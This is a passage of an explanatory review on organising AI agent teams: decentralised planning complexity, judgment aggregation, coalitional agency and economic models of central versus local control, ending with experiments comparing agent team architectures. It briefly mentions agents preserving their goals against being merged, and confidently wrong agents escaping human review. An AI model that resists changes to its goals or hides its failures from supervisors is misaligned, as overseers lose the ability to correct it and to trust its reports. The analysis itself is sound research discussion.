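Because there is only one $u$, the members' interests never conflict, so team theory has no incentive problem, as the economist Theodore Groves points out. The theory would fit an automated firm whose copies really shared its aims, but not a network of rival companies selling services to each other.

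In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979), Arrow and Radner apply team theory to an organisation in which a resource manager divides resources among many processes, each with its own manager who makes a local decision. In one of the communication patterns they compare, the resource manager has full information, while each process manager knows only local conditions.

How much the local managers lose by acting before the resource manager replies can depend on the number of processes. Suppose each of $n$ production lines needs either 1 or 3 tonnes of steel, with equal probability, and the resource manager divides $2n$ tonnes in proportion to need. Each local manager has to call in workers before learning how much steel the line will get. With two lines, a line that needs 3 tonnes gets all 3 if the other needs 1, but only 2 if the other also needs 3. With 1,000 lines, the average need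 is almost always within 5 per cent of 2 tonnes, so a line that needs 3 can expect very nearly 3. The resource manager still needs the reports, but the local managers lose little by not getting an early reply.

The coin game doesn't average out in this way. If 1,000 components each see a different fair coin flip and must all say whether the total number of heads is odd, a component that knows 999 of the flips still has only a 50% chance of being right.

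### Planning for two agents

In these examples, everyone decides once. Most AI agents act many times, and each action affects what they and the others see next. Computer scientists describe this with a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state that the agents may not fully see. Each agent receives its own observation and picks an action. The actions together determine the team's reward and the probability of each possible next state. An agent's *policy* specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might have had.

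The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of times the components observe and act. In the coin game, each component has four possible rules, so the pair has 16 combinations. If the components observe and act five times, each component's policy must specify an action for each of 62 possible histories, so there are $2^{62}$ policies for each component and $2^{124}$ for the pair, a number with 38 digits.

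A single agent also has a vast number of policies, but it needn't compare whole policies. It can use its history to work out how likely each state of the world is, and then choose the best action by reasoning backwards from the last step. It can ignore what it would have done after some other history. Two agents, A and B, can't divide the problem up like this. A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on what B has seen, and A doesn't know what that is. So A has to take B's whole policy into account, and B's best policy depends in turn on A's.

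Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how hard decentralised control can make planning. For problems with fewer steps than states, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete with one agent and NEXP-complete with two or more.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The computation may take exponentially long. NEXP is the class of problems a computer could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly whenever it had a choice. A "complete" problem is one of the hardest in its class, in the sense that one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it.

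Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time solution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. It follows that planning for two agents has none either. Most experts expect the same for one agent, but nobody has proved it. If a widely believed conjecture holds, the worst cases for two agents should take even longer than exponential time.

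The result still applies if the two agents' observations together reveal the entire state. In that case, planning is hard only because the knowledge is divided between the agents.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor. There are several types of tile, a fixed tile for one corner, and rules about which types can lie next to each other. A very short description can specify an enormous floor, since about 20 binary digits are enough for a side of a million squares. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and gives each agent the location of one of them, and each agent then names a tile. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling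 of the whole floor. Finding a perfect policy therefore solves the puzzle, which was already known to be NEXP-complete.

### What free messages change

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to the model. They first prove that when messages are free, no policy is better than telling everyone everything. Team members who share everything can work out what each of them would have known and said under any other scheme, even one in which they stay silent or lie, and then act in the same way.

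Once they share everything, all the agents have the same history. The team can then plan as if it were one agent that receives every observation and chooses every action. The table gives the difficulty in each case, and the problem is complete for the class named:

| What the agents see | Messages impossible or possibly costly | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
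| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | P |
| Part of the state may stay hidden from all of them | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains the problems whose proposed answers it can check in polynomial time.

A centre can take the place of the single agent if it receives every observation and can send each component an order before every action. The orders don't need to include reasons, and they can be much shorter than the information they are based on, like the single bit in the coin game.

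Pynadath and Tambe assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that agents remember everything. Language-model agents don't fully meet these assumptions because their context is limited and their messages are compressed. They may also fail to mention something important even when they could. Hidden-profile tasks, discussed later, test for this by giving each participant different facts.

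When messages cost something, agents have to decide which ones to send. STEAM, a program for coordinating teams of agents, uses a simple rule. Suppose one agent sees that the team has reached its goal. Let $\tau$ be the probability that some of the others haven't noticed, $C_{mt}$ the cost if they carry on regardless, and $C_c$ the cost of a message. The agent sends the message if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

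If there is a 10 per cent chance that the others will miss the news, and carrying on would reduce the team's reward by 50, a message is worth sending when it reduces the reward by less than 5. Pynadath and Tambe show that deciding exactly whether to send even this one message can require adding up the consequences of every possible future sequence of states and observations. They compared STEAM's rule with the exact calculation and found that STEAM tends to send too many messages in a significant range of situations.

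### What the worst case leaves open

The complexity results describe the hardest problems that fit the model, and many practical problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) analyses several special cases and shows that giving the agents a goal state doesn't by itself make planning easier. But the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if the agents together see the whole state and each agent's actions affect only its own observations and its own part of the world, as when two robots tidy separate warehouses. It can drop to P if the agents also have a single goal state and uniform costs.

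An engineer might also accept a policy that is good but not optimal. Guaranteeing a near-optimal result is still intractable in the worst case, but a system can work well without a guarantee. Language-model agents don't calculate optimal policies for every possible history, so these theorems can't predict how much performance a team of five such agents will lose by working apart, and researchers have to measure the loss by experiment.

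Easier planning does not necessarily mean better results. Pynadath and Tambe note that switching off all the sensors reduces the difficulty from NEXP to NP, but a team without sensors will usually do worse. Even a problem in P can be impractical to solve, because the time needed grows with the number of states, and a realistic world may have far too many.

### A group with opinions of its own

A team that has one goal and shares all its information is equivalent to a single agent. Real groups often have to reach a joint view while their members still disagree, and the group's opinion can then differ from those of its members in surprising ways.

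List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court with three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

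In the *discursive dilemma*, each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant goes free if the court votes on the conclusion, but is liable if it votes on the premises and applies the law to the results.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority in its favour, so a group that reasons from its majority views on the claims will make the sacrifice. Knowing every member's answer to a question is therefore not enough to predict the group's answer to it.

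The dilemma could easily arise in an AI system. Suppose an orchestrator asks three agents whether to pay an invoice, which it should do only if the goods arrived and the price is right. If the agents split like the judges, the payment depends on whether the orchestrator counts their verdicts or their answers on each point. To count their answers on each point, the orchestrator has to receive them, which requires more upward access.

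List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group of two or more people must judge two claims, their combination ("both are true") and the denial of that combination. No method can work for every set of individually rational opinions, treat all members alike and all claims alike, and always produce collective judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.

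Groups therefore have to give something up. They can let one member decide, as a centralised architecture does if its orchestrator may overrule the agents. They can vote only on the premises and deduce the rest, although members may disagree about which claims are the premises. They can also require large majorities. With $k$ claims to settle, counting a claim and its denial as one, a threshold of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes prevents contradictions. The court has three claims, so all three judges must agree. They aren't unanimous on any claim, so the court would decide nothing.

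Some groups avoid the problem because their members' opinions are similar enough. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority's judgements then always match the middle member's. Copies of one language model might agree often enough for majority voting to be safe, but the votes of near-identical copies would add little to the opinion of one.

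### Agents made of agents

A group's earlier decisions also constrain its later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When they decide in September whether to cut other spending, their earlier votes limit which answers make sense. The party needs to keep its commitments consistent even though different majorities may have made them, which is one reason to treat it as an agent.

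Jan Kulveit co-founded a research group that studies systems made up of people and AIs (Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024). Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. A system has hierarchical agency if the intentional stance is useful on at least two levels, for a "superagent" and for the subagents that compose it. For example, we can predict a company's bid for a contract from what the company wants, and its sales manager's behaviour from what she wants. The superagent doesn't have to be more powerful than its parts, so a university tea society could qualify although it has much less power than most of its members.

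Kulveit thinks that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of systems whose many parts act as one agent. He wants a theory that uses the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so that a person, a department and a company all fit one definition. It should represent the goals of each and the relations between levels. Game theory can describe employees who compete with each other, but it usually treats the company as the rules of their game, not as a player. Team theory treats the company as one agent only by assuming that nobody in it has a private goal. Kulveit's theory would have to describe, for example, a department that gradually steers the whole company towards its own interests.

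It may not be possible to say which agent a system "really" is. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of a fully automated firm, which an observer could describe as a market, a system that predicts its surroundings, or a single agent maximising some goal. The firm might count as aligned with human wishes under one description and misaligned under another. Testing which description is useful for prediction may not settle the question, because more than one can pass.

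The AI researcher Richard Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory of agency, one that applies equally to a mind, an organisation and a country. He had earlier argued that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals would become more systematic until each AI maximised one simple thing. In *Coalitional agency*, he considers why this might not happen. Bostrom argued that agents will usually try to preserve their goals, whatever those goals are, since an agent that loses a goal is less likely to achieve it. If a mind contains many goals, each with some influence, they might resist being merged. Ngo therefore models an agent as a coalition of subagents that all influence its decisions.

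Such a coalition can behave in ways that no ordinary maximiser would. Suppose subagent A values plan X at 1 and plan Y at 0, while B has the opposite values. They agree to choose the option with the highest product of their expected values, a standard rule for fair bargaining. X and Y both score $1 \times 0 = 0$. A coin flip between them gives each subagent an expected value of one half, so it scores one quarter, and the coalition prefers it to either plan. An agent that maximises the expected value of a single goal can never strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. This example proves Drexler's claim about systems of rational agents. The result depends on the bargaining rule, because a coalition that added the two values with fixed weights would behave exactly like a single maximiser.

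An objection to coalitional agency is that coalitions may not last. The subagents could pick a leader at random and let it rule, which would turn the system into an ordinary maximiser. But if a compromise plan Z is worth 0.7 to each of two subagents, both do better with Z than with a random leader, which would choose its own favourite plan and leave each of them with 0.5 on average. However, the bargaining rule provides no way to hold A to the agreement if A later gains enough power to impose its favourite plan, X.

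Ngo's proposal still lacks the mathematics that a full theory would need to explain which coalitions form, how they choose their bargaining rule, and what happens when subagents split or merge. Active inference, a neuroscience theory that describes perception and action as ways to reduce prediction errors, is another candidate for a scale-free theory, but it doesn't yet account well for competing goals within one agent.

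Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, which lists both Kulveit's and Ngo's work, estimates that the field has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers. They may not find a single theory, and builders of AI systems may not need one. Economists and political scientists use mathematics to study parts of a society, and usually combine several methods to understand the whole. Selection might explain some cooperation without a theory of bargaining, since the ants in a colony survive or die together, but it explains much less about how millions of unrelated people run a country.

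## Economic models of central control, local knowledge and human work

Team theory assumes that all members want the same outcome, but economists have also studied who should own and run things when people have their own interests and some of their knowledge is hard to pass on. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever get that information.

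### The person on the spot

Hayek was willing to assume that well-chosen experts could have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in everyday knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper earns a living by finding cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle or that a colleague has an unused skill. No single person has all of these facts, and many of them soon go out of date.

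Hayek thought that reports to a central planner would leave out details that mattered. To produce statistics, an office has to group together items that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A ministry might know that the country has 10,000 tonnes of spare timber without knowing that most of it is too wet to build with. Constant change makes this worse, because a board can't write one plan and keep to it when businesses survive by making small adjustments every day, such as finding another supplier when the first one fails to deliver. Hayek concluded that such decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

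That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody invents a new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why the price rose. They only need to know that tin has become scarcer compared with other things, and they can learn that from the price.

Hayek compared giving one authority all the relevant knowledge with giving individuals the little extra they need to fit their plans together, and he thought the second was much easier. In an organisation with a centre, the first would be upward access and the second downward access, although prices provide that extra knowledge without any centre.

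His conclusion therefore depends on how hard it is to transfer knowledge, and AI could change that. The shipper could tell anyone about a half-empty steamer, but there are too many such facts to pass on, and they soon go out of date. A baker who can feel when dough is ready may be unable to explain how, and economists call this kind of knowledge *tacit*.

### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, restate Hayek's argument as a model of a firm, such as a café chain, with a headquarters and two local managers. They compare central ownership, in which headquarters owns both cafés, with decentralised ownership, in which each manager owns her own café. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen, and the owner decides what they leave open, so ownership stands for control in the model.

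First the three parties agree on who owns what. Then each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they produce and bargain over the proceeds. If a manager expects to keep little of what her effort adds, she won't try very hard.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. Each of the three parties, headquarters and two managers, receives what it adds on arrival, averaged over the six orders in which they could arrive. The managers can work together only through headquarters. A manager arrives last in two of the orders, when all three can work together (weight 1/3). In one order, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager (weight 1/6). In the other three, she arrives before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone (weight 1/2).

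Let $g$ be the value that a little more effort by the manager adds when all three parties work together, and $v$ the value it adds when she works only with headquarters and they have only her café. Two more numbers describe the business:

- $\lambda$, which is at least 1, is the coordination gain. Effort is worth $\lambda$ times as much to a group that controls both cafés as to the same group with one.
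- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is local autonomy. It is the share of $v$ that the manager could achieve alone, with her own café.

Under central ownership, the manager's reward for extra effort is

$$\frac{g}{3} + \frac{\lambda v}{6}$$

The third case adds nothing, because without headquarters she has no café. If she owns the café, the reward is

$$\frac{g}{3} + \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2}$$

The $g/3$ cancels, so central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when $\lambda/6 > 1/6 + \alpha/2$. Multiplying by 6 gives

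$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

Headquarters has at least as strong an incentive to invest when it owns both cafés, because it can then achieve more with one manager or none. So if the inequality holds, all three parties have stronger incentives to invest. This increases the total, because each party keeps only part of the value of its effort and so tends to invest too little.

If a manager could achieve a fifth of $v$ alone, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.6. With a coordination gain of 2, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is $0.33v$ under central ownership and $0.27v$ if she owns the café. With a gain of 1.4, it is $0.23v$ under central ownership and still $0.27v$ if she owns the café, so the managers try harder as owners. Central ownership could still be better overall if headquarters' effort matters enough, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

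This comparison does not depend on headquarters making better decisions. The three parties together control both cafés under either arrangement, so $g$ is the same. Ownership matters only because it changes what each party could do if the bargaining broke down, which affects how hard they work beforehand. The model therefore explains who has reason to invest, a narrower question than Hayek's about who would decide well.

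### Knowledge that stays with the manager

To include Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that her café is worthless to anyone who lacks it. They first suppose that this knowledge can't be transferred. Headquarters can own both sets of ovens, but when it works with only one manager, nobody present knows how to run the other café, so there is no coordination gain. The manager's reward under central ownership therefore drops to $g/3 + v/6$. As an owner she still gets the extra $\alpha v/2$. Headquarters has the same incentives under either form of ownership, since it can no longer do anything alone.

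With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the comparison is now $0.17v$ against $0.27v$. A coordination gain of any size can't reverse it, because the three get that gain under both arrangements when they all work together. Managers should therefore own their cafés as long as they can achieve anything alone.

AI could reverse this again by making the knowledge transferable. Software can read old paper records, and models can learn from recordings and transcripts of skilled people at work, including things those people couldn't explain. Models also find patterns that no person knew, for example in card fraud. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig imagine a shopkeeper who knows that one customer always wants peppermint ice cream, and point out that Walmart can now learn such things from its tills. If the knowledge can move to headquarters together with the ovens, the two form one bundle, and the threshold of 1.6 applies again.

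The model leaves out some of the difficulty of moving local knowledge to headquarters. Somebody has to keep learning about the neighbourhood as it changes, and a manager who expects headquarters to copy what she learns has less reason to learn it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise the broader problem that central control may weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

Even when knowledge can move, headquarters may be unable to process it all. For $N$ similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only $K$ of their cafés at a time, the sufficient condition becomes

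$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With 100 cafés and $\alpha$ still at 0.2, the threshold is about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all of them, 2.4 if it can handle half, and 12 if it can handle ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise $K$, because models can now take in hundreds of pages or more at once and look up the rest. The formula counts a café as either handled or not, so it can't represent a headquarters that receives a report but overlooks the important line.

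### Reasons to keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that favour local control. Some signals are hard to record, such as a customer's expression. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, so an experienced radiologist may still recognise something that a model trained on common scans misses. Distance also favours local control, even if machines make every decision. A rover on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions from Earth when it reaches the edge of a crater, and some trading and military decisions have to happen within milliseconds.

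Contracts between machines would also have gaps, so a local agent might need authority to act when something unforeseen happens. The law can require a human decision, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to affect a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves. They add that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods, though Hayek would probably have considered the economy always turbulent.

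Their evidence for centralisation comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that set when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples. A co-founder said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". That put the manager in much the same position as the contractor described earlier. Walmart began linking its shops to its head office by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide what each shop would stock. These cases show that companies can take decisions away from managers once head office has the data, but not how often this is profitable.

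The broader statistics measure firm size and market concentration, which are weak evidence of who makes decisions within firms. The share of American retail sales held by the four largest firms rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig review find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. But a chain of any size can leave its shop managers many decisions or none. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that the data predate the kind of AI in the model. They predict larger firms, more concentration and less autonomy for local managers, but only the last of these is directly about a firm's internal organisation.

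#### Knowledge that moves the other way

The economist Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that much of the tacit knowledge in a franchise is at headquarters. Staff there know about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters available to everyone, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. In the model, this would raise $\alpha$, because she could do more alone. If $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.8.

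Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but think that strong coordination gains would still favour central control. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't always need common ownership. Shopify, for example, gives small sellers payment and logistics tools and leaves the business decisions to them. He also cites an innovation challenge in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. That result supports his claim that AI makes individuals more capable, but it doesn't show that they could compete with a firm whose teams also have AI.

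Goldfarb's argument also depends on the technology spreading widely. He notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, and he sees no reason in the model for access to narrow. But access to a chatbot is not the same as access to the most capable systems, and he says that competition between developers and the rules on open models will matter. He doesn't assume that decentralisation would be good for everyone, since cheap access to AI could also help people who plan cyberattacks.

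Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb treats it as a possible sign of the opposite. They are looking at different levels, the firm and the economy. One person would control everything inside such a company, but an economy with a million of them would be less centralised than one with a few giant firms. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If it could, he says, his own argument would equally predict a new age of small business.

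### Routine problems and exceptions

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why firms often use a hierarchy to decide who handles which problem. It is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem, so production workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the exceptions to specialists.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a model of this kind. Each person has a level of knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1. Each job comes with a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the difficulty until somebody tries to solve it. A person solves the problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so $z$ is also the share of problems she can solve. A solved problem produces one unit of output and an unsolved one produces nothing.

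A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver. Each request takes a fraction $h$ of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The solver's span of control is the number of workers, $n$, whose requests exactly fill that time:

$$h \times n \times (1-z) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

Suppose a request takes half a unit of a solver's time and the workers can solve 60 per cent of their problems. One solver can then support five workers, who together bring her two problems and take up all her time. If she can solve 90 per cent of problems, the team produces $5 \times 0.9 = 4.5$ units, whereas the six people working separately would produce $5 \times 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9$. If the workers could solve 80 per cent, she could support ten.

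Upward access is deliberately narrow. The solver hears only about problems that her workers couldn't handle, which protects the time of the person who knows most. The model also contains no person on the spot in Hayek's sense, because knowledge varies along a single scale and a solver can solve everything that her workers can, wherever they are.

### AI as worker, solver or adviser

In the model, firms can rent as many AI agents as they like, all with the same knowledge. *Autonomous* AI can do jobs itself as well as help others, while *non-autonomous* AI can only advise. Ide and Talamàs call autonomous AI "basic" if it knows as much as someone who would have been a worker without AI, and "advanced" if it knows as much as someone who would have been a solver.

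In one economic model, computing power is assumed to be plentiful compared with human time, so some autonomous agents have no person to work with and do jobs alone. This fixes the rent of an agent at the value of what it produces alone. If a solved problem is worth 1, an agent that can solve 85 per cent of problems rents for 0.85.

The worked cases assume that knowledge is spread evenly across the population, a request takes half a unit of time, and the AI's knowledge is either 0.425 or 0.85. Before AI, people with knowledge below about 0.76 are workers and those above it are solvers. The table shows the resulting incomes, in units of output, for the people with the least and the most knowledge.

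| AI in the economy | Where people go | Least knowledgeable | Most knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Basic, autonomous (0.425) | From routine work into solving | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Advanced, autonomous (0.85) | From solving into routine work | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Adviser only (0.425) | The least knowledgeable 10 per cent consult AI | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Adviser only (0.85) | The least knowledgeable 73 per cent consult AI | 0.85 | 1.24 |

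Basic autonomous AI is a cheap source of routine work. The best solvers leave their human workers and supervise AI agents instead, which lets some former workers become solvers. The least knowledgeable workers are left with weaker help. Before AI, their solver could answer about 76 per cent of problems, while their new one can answer about 53 per cent. The new solver keeps a slightly smaller share of what the team produces, but this does not make up for the weaker help.

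With advanced autonomous AI, people move in the other direction. No solver can know less than the AI, so people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 stop being solvers. But the least knowledgeable people get much better help. Two people who can solve nothing alone use all of one AI solver's time, and together they produce $2 \times 0.85 = 1.7$ units. After paying 0.85 to rent the AI, each person keeps 0.425, more than they earned before AI.

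The most knowledgeable person gains from both kinds of autonomous AI. She supervises about 3.5 agents with basic AI and about 13 with advanced AI, and earns 2 units after rent in each case. The agents work without her until they get stuck, so her role is roughly that of an approver. The people who always lose are those whose knowledge matches the AI's, because a firm can now rent an equivalent. Their income falls from 0.58 to 0.425 with basic AI, and from 1.00 to 0.85 with advanced AI.

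An AI that can only advise benefits different people from an autonomous one. Some computing power goes unused, so the price of computing power falls to zero, and people who can't solve any problems themselves keep the whole 0.85 that the AI's help lets them produce. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because an advisory AI can't do routine work for them and may compete with them as an adviser. In this economy, people use an AI adviser only if it can solve more than about 36 per cent of problems.

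For a given level of AI knowledge, autonomous AI always yields more total output than advice-only AI, which leaves computing power idle. Ide and Talamàs want regulators to notice that limiting AI to advice would therefore reduce output as well as inequality. Part of the extra output from autonomous AI goes to the owners of computing power, who earn nothing in the advice-only case, so other people gain less than the full difference in output.

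Some evidence fits these patterns. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of a customer-support centre where an AI assistant helped less-skilled staff considerably and experienced staff hardly at all, as expected of AI that advises workers. They also cite a study which found that, after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements fell for office jobs that need little knowledge and rose for executive jobs, as expected of basic autonomous AI. The first study measured the effect of a particular tool, but the second compared the job market before and after ChatGPT's release, and many other things affect hiring.

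#### A ceiling on what AI knows

Ide and Talamàs assume throughout that the AI's knowledge is less than 1, so some people always know more than it does. The gains to the most knowledgeable people depend on this assumption. If the AI could solve 99 per cent of problems, a person at the top would supervise 200 agents and still earn 2. Her income stays the same however close the AI gets to 1, because the agents ask for help less often and she can support more of them. If the AI reaches 1, the agents never ask, and she earns only the 1 unit she can produce alone, which is less than the 1.58 she earned before AI.

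So the model can't describe an automated firm whose central AI outthinks everyone. It also can't describe the approach to that point, because the change at 1 is sudden. The model assumes that agents always know when they have failed. In practice, a person supervising 200 nearly perfect agents would need to recognise the rare problems that only she could solve, and an agent that confidently gave a wrong answer would never appear in her queue.

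Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is more work than people and machines can do together, which rules out unemployment. In an extension, they let computing power exceed the available work. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and those who know more handle the problems it cannot solve.

### Uneven abilities

A single scale of knowledge poorly describes systems that can prove theorems but misread a floor plan. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, give knowledge two dimensions. The AI is better than people in one and worse in the other, and solving a problem requires enough knowledge in both. All people in this version are alike, so it cannot be used to compare rich and poor workers. The AI tries every problem first and passes its failures to a person, who spends a full unit of time on each.

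Sending problems through the AI changes which ones reach the person. It removes some that she could have solved, which makes her time less productive. It also removes some that would have defeated her, which makes her time more productive. Computing power is plentiful, so her wage equals the chance that she succeeds on a problem that the AI has failed to solve:

$$w = \frac{\text{problems only she can solve}}{\text{all problems the AI can't solve}}$$

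Of every 1,000 problems in the numerical example, the person and the AI can both solve 100, only the AI can solve 300, only the person can solve 200, and neither can solve 400. The AI passes the 600 problems it can't solve to the person, who solves 200 of them, so her wage is 0.33. Working alone, she would solve 300 of the 1,000 and earn 0.30.

If the AI improves in its weaker dimension, where she had the advantage, its abilities become more even, and her wage may rise or fall depending on which problems it learns to solve. Suppose it learns to solve 95 of the problems that only she could solve and 210 of those that neither could solve. She now receives 295 problems and solves 105, so her wage rises to 0.36. People are necessary for about half as many problems as before, but they spend less time on problems they cannot solve. If the AI had instead learned to solve 105 of hers and 190 of the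 others, she would solve 95 out of 305, and her wage would fall to 0.31.

The result also depends on whether the person and the AI can combine partial solutions. Neither can solve some problems alone, because the AI lacks knowledge in one dimension and she lacks it in the other. If she can always build on the AI's partial solution, the team already solves every hard problem that the AI is about to learn. Automating those problems then removes only successful work, so her wage always falls. If she can't use the AI's failed attempts, her wage can rise or fall. An improvement in the AI's stronger dimension raises her wage in both cases.

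This has consequences for experiments that compare a person and an AI together with the AI alone. In the first example above, the team solves 600 problems and the AI 400, a difference of 20 percentage points. After the improvement, the team solves 810 and the AI 705, so the difference is 10.5 points although the person's wage has risen. To get the wage, one has to divide the difference by the AI's failure rate:

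$$\frac{0.20}{0.60} = 0.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.105}{0.295} = 0.36$$

A shrinking difference is thus weak evidence that human work is becoming less valuable, at least where the AI tries each problem first and people see only its failures. If people and the AI both work on every problem from the start, the difference equals the wage.

The two-dimensional version restores part of Hayek's argument, because the person knows things that the AI doesn't. But the AI's weakness in one dimension is still an assumption. Once the AI matched people in that dimension too, no problem would require a person to solve it.

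### From assumptions to measurements

The proof that $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$ favours central ownership applies to a firm like the one Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe, but it doesn't show that any café chain has a coordination gain of 2 or a local autonomy of 0.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future work a test of whether firms that adopt AI actually centralise their decisions. The hierarchy models have more empirical support. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviewed the early empirical studies and reported that they had so far confirmed many of the main implications. However, those studies were about organisations of people, and an AI agent may differ from a human worker in the respects that matter here, such as how reliably it notices that it is stuck.

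The models give different results mainly because they start from different assumptions about knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that AI moves local knowledge to the centre, and in their model control moves there too. Goldfarb assumes that AI brings central knowledge to local owners, and the same equations then favour the local owner. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, a single change to what the AI is allowed to do, with its knowledge held fixed at 0.85, doubles the income of the least knowledgeable people and cuts that of the most knowledgeable by more than a third. None of these results can be treated as a forecast until the models' inputs have been measured.

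Some inputs are easier to measure than others. A firm could work out how many agents one person can support by recording how often its agents ask for help and how long each request takes. Records of human workloads from systems in use, discussed later, are a start. The coordination gain is harder to measure because it requires comparing a central and a distributed arrangement that do the same work with the same resources.

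## Experiments comparing central and distributed teams of AI agents

Kim and colleagues ran a large-scale comparison of central and distributed teams of AI agents. They tested the five architectures described earlier with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it was not tested on two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and task set.

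### Six kinds of task

All the architectures had the same tools and instructions for a given task. A team normally had three working agents, not counting any orchestrator. To succeed, an agent had to act several times and respond to what it found. The financial questions, for example, take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each.

The table gives a single agent's average success rate on five of the sets, and the relative change when a team did the work.

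| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

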